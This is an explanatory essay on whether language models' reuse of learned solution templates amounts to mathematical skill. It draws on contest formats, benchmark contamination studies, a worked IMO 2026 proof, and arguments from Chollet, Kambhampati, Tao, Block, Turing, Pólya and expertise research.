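# Whether reusing learned solution templates counts as mathematical skill

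## What a solution template is and why its reuse is disputed

A solution template is a stored sequence of steps, with slots to fill, that solves a recognisable type of mathematics problem. One example is a routine for finding the last digit of a large power. To find the last digit of 7^2026, a solver lists the last digits of the first few powers of 7, which repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. The solver then divides 2026 by 4, the length of the cycle, and uses the remainder, 2, to pick the second digit, 9. The base and the exponent are the slots, so anyone who has learned the routine can find the last digit of 3^501 without a new idea.

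Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve many mathematics problems by reusing solution templates, which are patterns they learned in training. Teenagers who prepare for mathematics contests do the same. Some people hold that this reuse undermines the claim that the models can do mathematics, while others hold that it is exactly what mathematical ability is. The dispute matters in practice because people use contest scores to guess how a model will do in research, where there may not yet be a template to learn.

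### How contests work and how models train for them

Math contests differ in what contestants must submit. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs two that often come up in discussions of AI. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), they write full proofs for six problems in nine hours over two days. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students, has the same format as the USAMO, with up to seven points for each problem.

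Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out in mid-2025 that a correct final value without a proof earns at most one of the seven points on an IMO problem. By contrast, a lucky guess or a remembered number can earn full credit on an AIME question. According to Epoch AI, all the IMO's proof problems require care and good knowledge of contest math, and the easiest require little more. Harder ones also require abstraction (deriving general truths about the objects in the problem), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (completing a solution with many steps).

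A language model learns mathematics in stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it assign a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. That text includes textbooks, contest archives, training handouts and forum threads full of solutions. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. NVIDIA's engineers describe similar stages for a family of openly released models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

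When only the final answer counts, an attempt earns the same reward whether the model remembered the number, used a template or found a new approach. A program can check a three-digit integer instantly, but a person has to read a proof unless it is translated into a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can verify. Epoch AI linked the models' weakness at proofs in mid-2025 to this reliance on short answers. The weakness did not last, and language models reached gold-medal scores at the IMO that same summer.

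### Contamination and the ladder of reuse

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has seen a question before may reproduce the answer, in which case its score measures exposure. Exact copies are fairly easy to find, since a program can search for shared runs of words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting them is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the problem can remain and still point to the answer.

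NVIDIA's engineers checked their training data against the tests they planned to use and found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 contest-style questions. Several matches were Chinese translations, and some of those added a final step, such as asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction that was the original answer. A word search would almost entirely miss such problems. The engineers removed the matches before training, using a second language model to judge whether one text gave away the other.

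In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates. These are items that share the logical core of a test question but word it differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. They then reproduced the filters that several developers had published, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The rate of duplicates could be quite different for olympiad proofs. Still, a developer's assurance that it filtered out the test questions doesn't establish that it also removed their semantic duplicates.

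A solver can also reuse much less than a whole problem. One from the February 2026 round of HMMT (2026), the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, makes a convenient illustration. The numbers 1 to 2100 are on a board. Mark repeatedly erases two numbers and writes their greatest common divisor (gcd, the largest number that divides both) and their least common multiple (lcm, the smallest number that both divide). He stops when no move would change anything, and contestants must compute how many divisors the 2026th smallest number then has. The answer is 3840. A solver who gets it may have drawn on any of the following, from the most specific to the most general:

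1. **A remembered answer.** The solver has seen this problem and writes down 3840.
2. **A remembered solution of a near copy.** The solver has seen the problem with 3000 numbers on the board, and repeats the calculation with 2100.
3. **A template for the problem type.** For any board where gcds and lcms replace numbers, fix a prime p and note how many times p divides each number (its exponent). The gcd takes the smaller of two exponents and the lcm takes the larger, so the exponents change places and nothing else happens to them. The starting numbers and the final question are the slots.
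4. **A general technique.** When a process keeps changing some object, look for a quantity that the process leaves alone. This applies to boards, card games, tilings and much else, and the solver has to find the right quantity afresh each time.
5. **General advice on searching.** Try small cases, work backwards from the goal, drop a condition and see what breaks. None of this mentions boards or primes.

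A solver can reuse a remembered answer, a near copy, or a solution template, and each leaves more work to do than the one before. Contamination concerns the first two. Few people dispute that a score based on those is poor evidence of ability, but disagreement begins with templates.

The boundary between reusing a template and contamination is not sharp, and people who work on contamination have been broadening their definition to include more abstract similarities. NVIDIA's judge could label a training problem "method leakage" if the same method solved the test problem and only surface details or numbers differed. The engineers removed the problem as contamination if the judge also rated the unfair advantage at three or more on a scale from zero to four. A shared topic did not count. Spiesberger and colleagues instructed their judge to count a training item as a duplicate if it supplied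 the insight for the test problem. Under either standard, a sufficiently narrow template counts as contamination.

Detection also gets harder as the resemblance between questions becomes more general. NVIDIA's engineers tested their filters on questions they had deliberately altered. The filters caught 93% to 97% of the paraphrased questions, depending on the test set, but only 65% to 74% of those that a model had rewritten in more general form. The strongest rewrites often kept too little detail to identify the original question. The difficulty is partly one of principle, because a sufficiently general rewrite shares only a method with the original, and nobody proposes to delete every use of a method from the training data.

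Olympiad organisers draw a similar line between remembered problems and learned techniques for human contestants. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), proposed problems should be new and must not have appeared in any other competition, and team leaders must say so if they or their team already know a shortlisted problem. The regulations do not limit how many techniques contestants can learn beforehand.

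### A worked example: IMO 2026 Problem 1

Luxembourg proposed the first problem on the IMO paper (2026). A blackboard holds 2026 integers greater than 1, not necessarily different. In a move, Confucius chooses two integers m and n, both greater than 1, from different places on the board, and replaces them with gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). He continues for as long as he can. Contestants had to prove that (a) whatever he chooses, after finitely many moves exactly one integer M on the board is greater than 1, and (b) M does not depend on his choices.

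M is not always the gcd of the starting numbers, even when there are only two. The numbers 12 and 18 have gcd 6 and lcm 36, and 36/6 = 6, so the board becomes 6, 6. The next move gives 6 and 6/6 = 1, and the game ends with M = 6. Since 6 is also the gcd of 12 and 18, a solver might guess that M always equals the gcd. But from 4 and 8 the board goes to 4, 2, then 2, 2, then 2, 1, so M is 2 while the gcd of 4 and 8 is 4.

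For part (a), we score each board by adding the number of prime factors of all its entries, counted with repetition, to the number of entries greater than 1. The boards in the first run score 8, then 6, then 3. To show that every move lowers the score, we use the fact that m and n multiply to gcd(m, n) × lcm(m, n), while the two numbers that replace them multiply to lcm(m, n). There are two cases.

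- If m and n share a factor, the board loses at least one prime factor. The count of entries greater than 1 cannot rise, because both of the old entries were already greater than 1.
- If m and n share no factor, the new entries are 1 and mn. All the prime factors survive, but the board has one fewer entry greater than 1.

The score is a whole number and can't fall below zero, so the moves must end. They end only when fewer than two entries exceed 1. A move never turns both of its entries into 1, since the product of the new entries is lcm(m, n), so exactly one entry greater than 1 remains.

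For part (b), fix a prime p and look only at its exponents. If p has exponent a in m and b in n, then it has exponent min(a, b) in the gcd and max(a, b) in the lcm. The move therefore turns the pair (a, b) into (min(a, b), |a − b|). Any number that divides both a and b also divides their difference, and any number that divides the smaller one and the difference divides both a and b. Hence

gcd(a, b) = gcd(min(a, b), |a − b|),

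and the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of p on the board never changes. At the end every entry except M is 1, where p has exponent 0, so this common divisor is simply the exponent of p in M. The starting numbers fix it for every prime, and with it they fix M. In the run from 4 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3, their gcd is 1, and M is 2^1.

The proof uses an invariant, which is a quantity that the moves leave unchanged, and a monovariant, which is a quantity that changes in only one direction. Both are standard in contest training. *TJUSAMO 2011* (Lee and Kessler, 2011), a two-page handout for American high-school students, defines them on its first page and includes the fact that a bounded whole-number monovariant forces a process to stop, which is the argument for part (a).

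The setting was familiar too. In Problem 7 of the same handout, each move replaces two numbers on a board with their gcd and lcm, and students must prove that the numbers eventually stop changing and that the final values do not depend on the moves. A version of it was problem 8 in the final round of the 2004 Swiss olympiad, according to MathDB's *replace a,b with gcd(a, b) and lcm(a, b)* (2022). It also opens Colorado Mesa University's practice list *Invariants & Semi-Invariants*, which credits it to the book *Putnam and Beyond*. The HMMT question from five months before the IMO is a related numerical problem. In Problem 11 of Lee and Kessler's handout, a player picks two numbers x ≤ y on a board and replaces y with y − x. The IMO move does the same to the exponents of each prime.

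But the old template fails here. On the older board, moves only rearrange the exponents, so the full list of exponents is the invariant. On the IMO board, one move can change the list. When 12 and 18 become 6 and 6, the exponents of 2 go from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1. A solver who applies the template without checking this writes a wrong proof. The template's first step, passing to prime exponents, still works, but the invariant has to come from somewhere else, most likely Euclid's algorithm, which finds a gcd by repeated subtraction. The olympiad coach Evan Chen (2026) remarks in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* that the whole process is essentially Euclid's algorithm run on 2026 numbers at once.

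Under NVIDIA's definition of method leakage, the handout's problem 7 probably does not contaminate IMO Problem 1, because the two differ in more than surface details and numbers. It does contaminate the other versions of the gcd-and-lcm board. Readers who think this distinction is too fine to matter much already lean towards one side of the dispute.

Trained contestants found Problem 1 easy. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that the South African team, which finished 57th, took 39 of the 42 available points on it but only two points on each of Problems 3 and 6. One team is a small sample, but its scores fit Epoch AI's description of a first problem as one that might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate.

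### Three answers

Suppose a solver, human or machine, has read the handout and then uses its technique to write a correct proof of IMO 2026 Problem 1, a new problem. What does the proof show about the solver?

One view is that such a solution does not show mathematical skill. The solver recognised a type of problem, applied the standard tools for it and took the missing piece from an algorithm that every contestant knows. Other people had done the inventive part long before. On this view, success here predicts success on similar problems but predicts little about problems that have no established methods.

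The opposite answer is that mathematical skill consists of this. The solver had to see a board of integers as a board of exponents, notice that the usual invariant breaks, and find one that holds. Knowing the right material is not enough to do this. Epoch AI gives the example of Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO, which is related to Gabriel graphs. The language models of the time recognised the connection, which the organisers probably did not expect any contestant to do, but still could not solve the problem.

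The remaining view is that whether reuse counts as skill depends on what the solver already knew. A proof that uses an invariant is routine for a student who practiced similar problems last week, but a discovery for one who has never heard of invariants. This standard is hard to apply to language models because their training data covers so much. Epoch AI does not consider it cheating for a model to draw on obscure knowledge, but says the model's success can indicate "less innate mathematical skill" if that knowledge spared it the work of inventing an abstraction. Judging how much skill a correct proof shows would then require considering what was in the training data.

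## The case that reusing templates is not mathematical skill

Most people who deny that template reuse shows mathematical skill accept that the models' answers are correct. What they doubt is that a correct answer from a model is as good a sign of ability as the same answer from a teenager. No single author sets out the whole argument, but when we assemble it from its parts it has four premises:

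1. A correct solution is evidence of a skill only if the problem demanded what that skill consists in.
2. Mathematical skill consists in working out how to solve a problem when you have no method ready for it.
3. A solver who has stored a template for a problem can solve it without doing this.
4. Language models have stored templates for many of the problems that people test them on, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

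A high score by itself therefore gives little support to the claim that a model has mathematical skill, though it doesn't show that the model lacks it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skilled contestant would solve a certain problem 60% of the time and an unskilled one 3% of the time. A correct solution then multiplies the odds that the contestant is skilled by 60/3 = 20. Now suppose that an unskilled solver with a huge store of templates would solve the problem 50% of the time. A correct solution multiplies the odds that a solver is skilled, rather than unskilled with such a store, by only 60/50 = 1.2, so the problem barely helps to distinguish the two.

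The argument depends heavily on its definition of skill, and anyone who thinks mathematicians mostly choose and adapt known methods will reject that definition. The claim that models work from stored templates, however, is empirical, and people have tested it.

### Do models fetch solutions or build them?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, gave the stored-template idea its best-known form. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs, with the prompt as a search query. If a user asks for a poem rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" point to a template with two slots, one for the poem and one for the name Shakespeare. Chollet added that the database's entries blend into each other, so a user can retrieve things between the stored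 entries that nobody put in, though some of them will be wrong.

In June 2024 Chollet applied the idea to mathematics in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which models were already scoring about 95%, and read one out. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The three groups have 6, 10 and 3 students, which leaves 11. Patel thought a model had to do some reasoning to solve the problem. Chollet called GSM8K a "memorization benchmark", since a solver needs only a template for adding up shares and subtracting them from the whole.

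Chollet was willing to call template reuse reasoning under one definition, in which a solver finds the right template, puts in the new values and runs it. Under the definition he cares about, a solver with no suitable program in memory builds a new one on the spot from pieces of old ones. He agreed with Patel that this takes a stock of memorised pieces, but argued that adding more templates never produces the ability to build new programs, because the possible tasks are infinite and the world keeps changing. He says the extra templates add "skill" but not "intelligence". So he would accept that a template user has mathematical skill in the everyday sense. His argument supports the case against only if mathematical skill means what he calls intelligence.

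Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reached a similar view by testing models on planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he described what they do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns an exact record, a language model generates a likely continuation word by word, so it may not repeat even memorised text exactly. His group gave GPT-4 problems from Blocks World, in which a planner has to stack blocks in a required order using a few permitted moves. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of them. When the group changed the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic the same, GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software still solved the problems.

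A drop in scores on disguised problems is better evidence of template retrieval than a low score would be, because the disguised problems can be solved by the same method as the originals, and a solver who works from the rules should still be able to solve them. But people also find familiar logic harder in unfamiliar words, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a solver was only retrieving templates.

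Kambhampati wrote that if developers trained a model on planning problems and it improved, they would merely have turned planning into retrieval. Chollet told Patel that if a language model did well on his own puzzles, one would have to check whether it had trained on millions of similar ones. Each caution is reasonable, but together they could make the position impossible to refute, though in practice both men changed their minds within months.

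Kambhampati's group changed its assessment after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a new kind of model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The group tested an early version in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and called it "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. It solved 52.8% of the disguised block problems, while most earlier models had solved none. A month later, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group wrote that o1 adds "System 2-like abilities" to a language model, using the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The group's heading for this change was "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning".

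Chollet's revision was more dramatic because he had made a forecast. Each small puzzle in his test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised solution shouldn't help. In the June interview he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. In December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use 172 times as much computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet still described older models as "memorize, fetch, apply" but said o3 could recombine its knowledge into a new program while working on a task. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training,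 so practice may explain part of the score.

The claim has since become narrower. ARC Prize (2025) says AI reasoning is reliable in fields where the model has enough background knowledge and something can check its answers, and lists the gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO among its evidence. But contest mathematics meets both conditions, so success there can't show how models perform when they lack the knowledge. Chollet and colleagues repeated the claim in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describing AI reasoning as constrained by how much of a field the model's knowledge covers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argued that models had moved from memorising tasks to memorising chains of reasoning for particular kinds of task. The foundation also had some direct evidence of exposure to ARC puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for their colours although the prompt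 never mentioned the code or the name of the test.

*ARC-AGI-3* is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. The result provides little direct evidence about mathematics, because scores depend on how few moves a player makes and a game isn't a proof. Chollet used it to restate his original point in an interview that month, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, saying that models have "very low ability to recombine" what they know. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 statement that the o series had fixed the problem, unless he now means that the ability exists but is weak.

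Some papers that allege memorisation don't test for it. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 158 short questions. Average accuracy was 85% when the prompt included the correct answer and 28% when it contained only the question. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' memory is tied mainly to answers. But almost anyone does better after being told the answer, and the experiment varied the prompt, not the models' training data.

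Models can do more than fetch finished solutions, so the simplest version of the claim is false. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, days after OpenAI had solved ten major open problems for which no one had a finished solution. How far a model can get from the patterns it has learned is still an open question.

### What a contest demands of someone who has read everything

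The argument about evidence relies only on the fact that models prepare far more than people do, not on any theory of how models work. Kambhampati compares this to the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have revealed something about how they think. Now that the question is in interview guides, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has read one. A model can prepare without the limits of a human candidate, who has, in Kambhampati's words, "a life on the side".

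International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) organisers try to prevent students from solving problems by reusing templates. Po-Shen Loh, who coached the US team for ten years, has described how national coaches meet to choose the problems and try to avoid any that resemble an earlier one. Coaches often found a similar problem in an obscure old contest, and the group then rejected the proposal. Students who are used to learning from examples and repeating the steps often get stuck when they first try such problems.

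Loh made this point in favour of AI, in response to the news that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. He argued that because the problems are non-standard by design, solving them had to do with discovery and was quite different from passing a standardised test by matching patterns.

A sceptic can reply that problems that are non-standard for contestants may be standard for a model. The coaches are choosing problems for teenagers, and they can reject a problem as familiar only if one of them remembers something similar. IMO 2026 Problem 1 was selected even though similar, older problems existed. A contestant may never have seen those, but a model could have read them all, and it would then need much less of the invention that Loh describes than the contestant would.

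How much weaker varies by problem. On Problem 1, a model that had learned the old template would still have had to find a different invariant. Wide reading makes a contest easier but doesn't necessarily remove what it was supposed to test. Loh's remark therefore can't settle the question for either side until someone compares the particular problem with what the solver had seen.

A contest may also require little creativity. Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof might reveal nothing if none of the problems required much creativity, because the system could then use brute force to reach solutions that people would find hard. After two language models won gold, Epoch AI judged in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already do. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had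 solved. This supports the sceptic's view of that year's medals, but for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

### Does it matter where a trick came from?

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medallist, wrote on the social network Mastodon in December 2025 that he doubted current tools could reach anything like genuine artificial general intelligence, but that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He defined cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means may be random or rely on brute-force computation, they may be ungrounded or fallible, and they may be either impossible to interpret or "traceable back to similar tricks found in an AI's training data". For these reasons, Tao wrote, the results don't come from true intelligence.

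Tao compares the effect to a magic trick, which can lose its wonder or earn a more technical respect once the audience learns how it works. Yet he grants that the tools succeed at a widening range of tasks, especially when strict checking removes the bad attempts, and at a scale no individual could match. He recommends treating them as random generators of thoughts that are sometimes clever and often useful. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* adds that he had recently praised how AI sped up his own work. Tao's post predates the major results of 2026, so it doesn't show what he thinks of them.

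Traceability is too strict a test of intelligence. The proof of IMO 2026 Problem 1 can be traced to Euclid's algorithm no matter who writes it, and most good human proofs use tricks learned from someone else. Under Tao's list, a method counts against the model if nobody can interpret it or if somebody can trace it to its source, so very little could pass.

His stronger point is that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together to some extent in people, but are much less connected in AI tools, which developers often optimise for cleverness. As in the argument about evidence, an examiner who sees a student's clever proof can infer a good deal about what else the student can do, because the two abilities usually come together in students. The examiner has no similar experience with models to support that inference.

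Kambhampati's criterion is instead whether the solver can check its answer. He does not object to spotting patterns and guessing, which he associates with George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a classic guide to solving mathematics problems. But he counts a guess as reasoning only if the solver can establish from first principles that it is right. A number on an AIME answer sheet never meets this standard, since it comes with no justification. A correct olympiad proof seems to meet it wherever the idea came from, because the proof is the justification. The standard is harder to apply when a model produces hundreds of attempts and separate software rejects the bad ones. Kambhampati recommends this arrangement for practical use, and he would credit the software with identifying the correct attempt.

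### Ryle's recruits and Block's machine

Suspicion of stored methods long predates language models. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits, which people acquire by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they acquire by training. Army recruits learn to slope arms by repeating the same motions, and children learn their multiplication tables in much the same way. Recruits learn to shoot and read maps by training, in which an instructor criticises their attempts and they gradually learn to use their own judgement. A person acting from pure habit does the same thing every time, while a person with a trained capacity adjusts to what happened last time. Ryle's example of a trained capacity is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark, who watches every step and is ready for something to go wrong.

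Two contestants may both remember the older board when they meet Problem 1 and start from the same stored template. The one who writes that the list of exponents never changes is acting like the drilled recruit, while the one who tries the numbers 12 and 18, sees the list change and looks for another invariant is acting like the mountaineer. Ryle's distinction depends on whether the solver notices when the method doesn't fit. It doesn't support the idea that using a stored method is unintelligent in itself, since Ryle himself said that training includes plenty of drill.

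Ned Block, an American philosopher, described a purer case in his paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. In his example, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. A judge types a remark. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with this remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on for the hour. The machine would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies was that of the programmers who wrote the list.

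Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself. The same argument applies to mathematics. A machine that stored a list of problems with their solutions would get full marks on every problem on the list, but nobody would say that it could do mathematics. This is the clearest support for the premise that a score is evidence of a skill only if the problems required that skill.

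A template user differs from this machine first in how much it has to store. A table with the last digit of every power whose base and exponent are both at most 1,000 needs a million entries. The template replaces that table with one short routine that also works for exponents in the billions. For Problem 1, even if no number on the board exceeds 100, there are more than 10^170 possible boards, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he needed only a possible case. A real model has limited storage, so if it succeeds on enough new problems of a given kind, it can't be looking each of them up.

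Block's machine matches the conversation so far exactly, but a template user must choose a template. The text of Problem 1 never mentions prime exponents, so the solver has to see that they matter. A sceptic can answer that this choice may be another stored association. Contest training teaches such cues, and a well-drilled student who sees a gcd and an lcm on a blackboard will think of prime exponents almost automatically. If the cue leads to a template that fits, the whole solution is two retrievals, and it is fair to give most of the credit for the ideas to the people who invented the template and taught the cue.

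This answer works less well when the template has to change. Someone who has stored only the older solution has no instructions for a case where the exponents do more than change places. The solver has to check whether the template applies, see that it doesn't, and find a replacement. An association with Euclid's algorithm may supply one, but the solver still has to confirm that it works on this board. MATH-Perturb tests whether models make such checks, using contest problems altered so that the original method no longer works. Recalling an answer shows no more skill than Block's machine does, and following a fixed routine like the one for last digits shows only a little more. But the comparison with the machine is much weaker when a solver repairs a template, and so is the premise that a stored template lets a solver avoid working anything out.

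A sceptic who follows Ryle would also look for different evidence from one who follows Block. Ryle cared about how a person copes as circumstances change, and he distrusted appeals to hidden inner processes, so a sceptic who agrees with him should be willing to credit a model with skill after seeing it handle enough altered problems. For Block, the inner process decides the question. A sceptic who agrees with him can treat wide success as a strong hint that the model isn't using a list, but would still want to know how it found the solutions.

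## The case that reusing templates is mathematical skill

Block's machine was meant to refute a view that goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) proposed conversation as a test of whether machines can think, and spent much of the paper answering objections. The case for template reuse can start from one of those answers, in which he asked whether human originality is any different.

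Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. A common variant of this objection says that a machine can never do anything really new. Alan Turing replied to the objection by asking who could be sure that their own original work hadn't come from what they had been taught, or from applying familiar general principles. If mathematicians can't rule this out for their own best theorems, tracing a machine's proof back to its training doesn't show that the proof lacks something human proofs have.

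Turing said only that this reply would parry the objection "for a moment" and didn't develop it. He put more weight on a mistaken assumption he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who assumes this will see no merit in merely working out consequences from general principles. IMO 2026 Problem 1 shows why that is wrong, because trained contestants know Euclid's algorithm but still have to notice that it applies to the exponents on the board.

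Turing also observed that people are rarely impressed by an explanation of how a machine could do something, because they think the method, whatever it is, is "really rather base". Tao describes much the same reaction in his comparison with a magic trick.

Turing probably would not have accepted just any correct answer as a sign of understanding. He noted that examiners already used oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. A mathematics examiner could ask the author of a proof of Problem 1 why the full list of exponents is not an invariant, or which step would fail if the board contained zeros. Someone who had only memorised the proof would soon get stuck. Block's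 machine would pass, but only because it has an impossibly large store of prepared answers.

### Old problems and a few tricks

Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) treats the reuse of old solutions as the normal way to do mathematics. Its checklist for a solver without a plan includes "Have you seen it before?" and "Do you know a related problem?" A solver who finds a related problem should ask whether its result or method would help, and whether adding something to the new problem would make the old one usable.

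Pólya could hardly imagine a problem unrelated to every previously solved problem, and thought that if one existed, nobody could solve it. This challenges the sceptic's premise that skill means working out what to do without a ready method. If Pólya is right, even a solver without a ready method starts from old solutions, and the skill lies in getting from them to the new one. Chollet's definition of intelligence is closer to this view than it first appears, because it involves building a new program from pieces of old ones.

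One of Pólya's examples shows how a solver can learn both a narrow pattern and a general one from the same solution. The task is to construct a triangle, given one side, the angle opposite that side and the height above it. Once the given side, BC, is drawn, only the third corner, A, is missing. The height puts A on a line parallel to BC, and the angle puts it on a circular arc that ends at B and C. A is where the line and the arc meet.

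The narrow pattern, a solution template for geometric constructions, is to reduce the problem to finding a single point, then find that point where two curves cross. The general pattern is to keep part of the condition, drop the rest and see how far the unknown can still vary. Pólya used this technique on the crossword clue "Forward and backward part of a machine (5 letters)." He kept the meaning, ignored the spelling and listed lever, screw, wheel, shaft, hinge and motor. Then he brought back the condition that the word should also make sense backwards, and got "rotor".

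Pólya found some kinds of reuse more impressive than others. He wrote that solvers should know the usual combinations of ideas thoroughly and try them first, since these are enough for simpler problems. Hard problems need unusual combinations, and finding them shows a solver's ingenuity. He also thought that solvers could usually remember related problems easily, but might remember too many and have to choose a useful one.

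In his 1996 talk *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught*, the MIT mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota argued that even the best mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use over and over. He recalled his annoyance when a well-known number theorist said dismissively that a few tricks accounted for all the work of Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. Rota later read some of David Hilbert's papers on invariant theory with care and was surprised to find that Hilbert had proved one deep theorem after another with the same few tricks.

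In the same talk, Rota passed on the physicist Richard Feynman's advice on how to be a genius, which was to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind and test every new trick you hear of on each of them. Once in a while one will work, and people will wonder how you did it. Since somebody else invented the trick, all the credit you get is for matching it to the problem.

Rota's evidence is two anecdotes, which a sceptic can also use. Hilbert may have invented some of the tricks he kept reusing, which takes more skill than learning them. And a mathematician who proves many theorems with a few tricks must be adapting each trick a great deal, whereas a model that solves as many problems with thousands of narrow templates could be adapting them much less. Rota's remark is therefore better evidence that reusing techniques is mathematical skill than that reusing templates is.

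### What experts know that novices don't

Psychologists' studies of how experts and novices differ support the case more firmly than what mathematicians say about themselves. Psychologists call a stored pattern for a type of problem a schema. John Sweller defined a schema as something that lets a solver recognise a problem as belonging to a category that normally requires particular moves, which is close to the definition of a solution template. Matuschak quotes this definition in notes on Sweller's 1988 paper, *Cognitive load during problem solving*. In that paper, Sweller wrote that considerable evidence pointed to schemas as the main thing that distinguishes experts from novices in problem-solving skill.

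Hinsley, Hayes and Simon found that college students could sort algebra word problems into types very quickly, sometimes after only the first phrase. A student who hears "a river steamer" may expect a question about travelling with and against a current, and so have a plan before hearing any numbers. If the steamer takes two hours to travel 12 miles downstream and three hours to return, its speeds are 6 and 4 miles an hour. Its speed in still water is halfway between them, at 5, and the current runs at 1.

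After describing the algebra result in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked what kinds of categories experts use. They gave 24 problems from a physics textbook to eight advanced doctoral students, who served as the experts, and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil and paper, each person sorted the problems into groups based on how they would solve them.

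Both the undergraduates and the doctoral students made about eight and a half categories on average, but they grouped the problems very differently. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on sloping planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike but both required conservation of energy, and six paired two problems that both required Newton's second law. The doctoral students were slower at first, taking 45 seconds a problem compared with the undergraduates' 30, probably because they had to analyze each problem further before categorizing it.

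Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the physical laws separately, so two problems could describe the same situation but need different laws. A novice sorted them by object. A physics professor sorted them by law and matched the researchers' classification on all but one problem. A fourth-year physics undergraduate also sorted by law but split those groups by object, for example separating force problems with springs from other force problems. Each result comes from one person, so the results illustrate the pattern from the first study but add little statistical weight to it.

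In one study, researchers asked two experts and two novices to say everything they could, in three minutes, about each of 20 types of problem. For "inclined plane", one novice talked at length about the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned the conservation of energy only at the end. One of the experts began with Newton's laws and the conservation of energy, and gave the conditions under which each applies. Both had detailed schemas, but the expert's also included a method and an applicability check, the step where a solver tests whether a template's conditions hold in the problem at hand.

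A problem about a block dropped onto a spring shows why this matters. When one expert read that the block fell from a height, she thought of conservation of energy. She checked that the problem had a clear beginning and end and that friction would not use up any energy, then set the block's energy at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring. A novice given the same problem recalled the formulas for the force of gravity and the force of a spring, and set the two forces equal.

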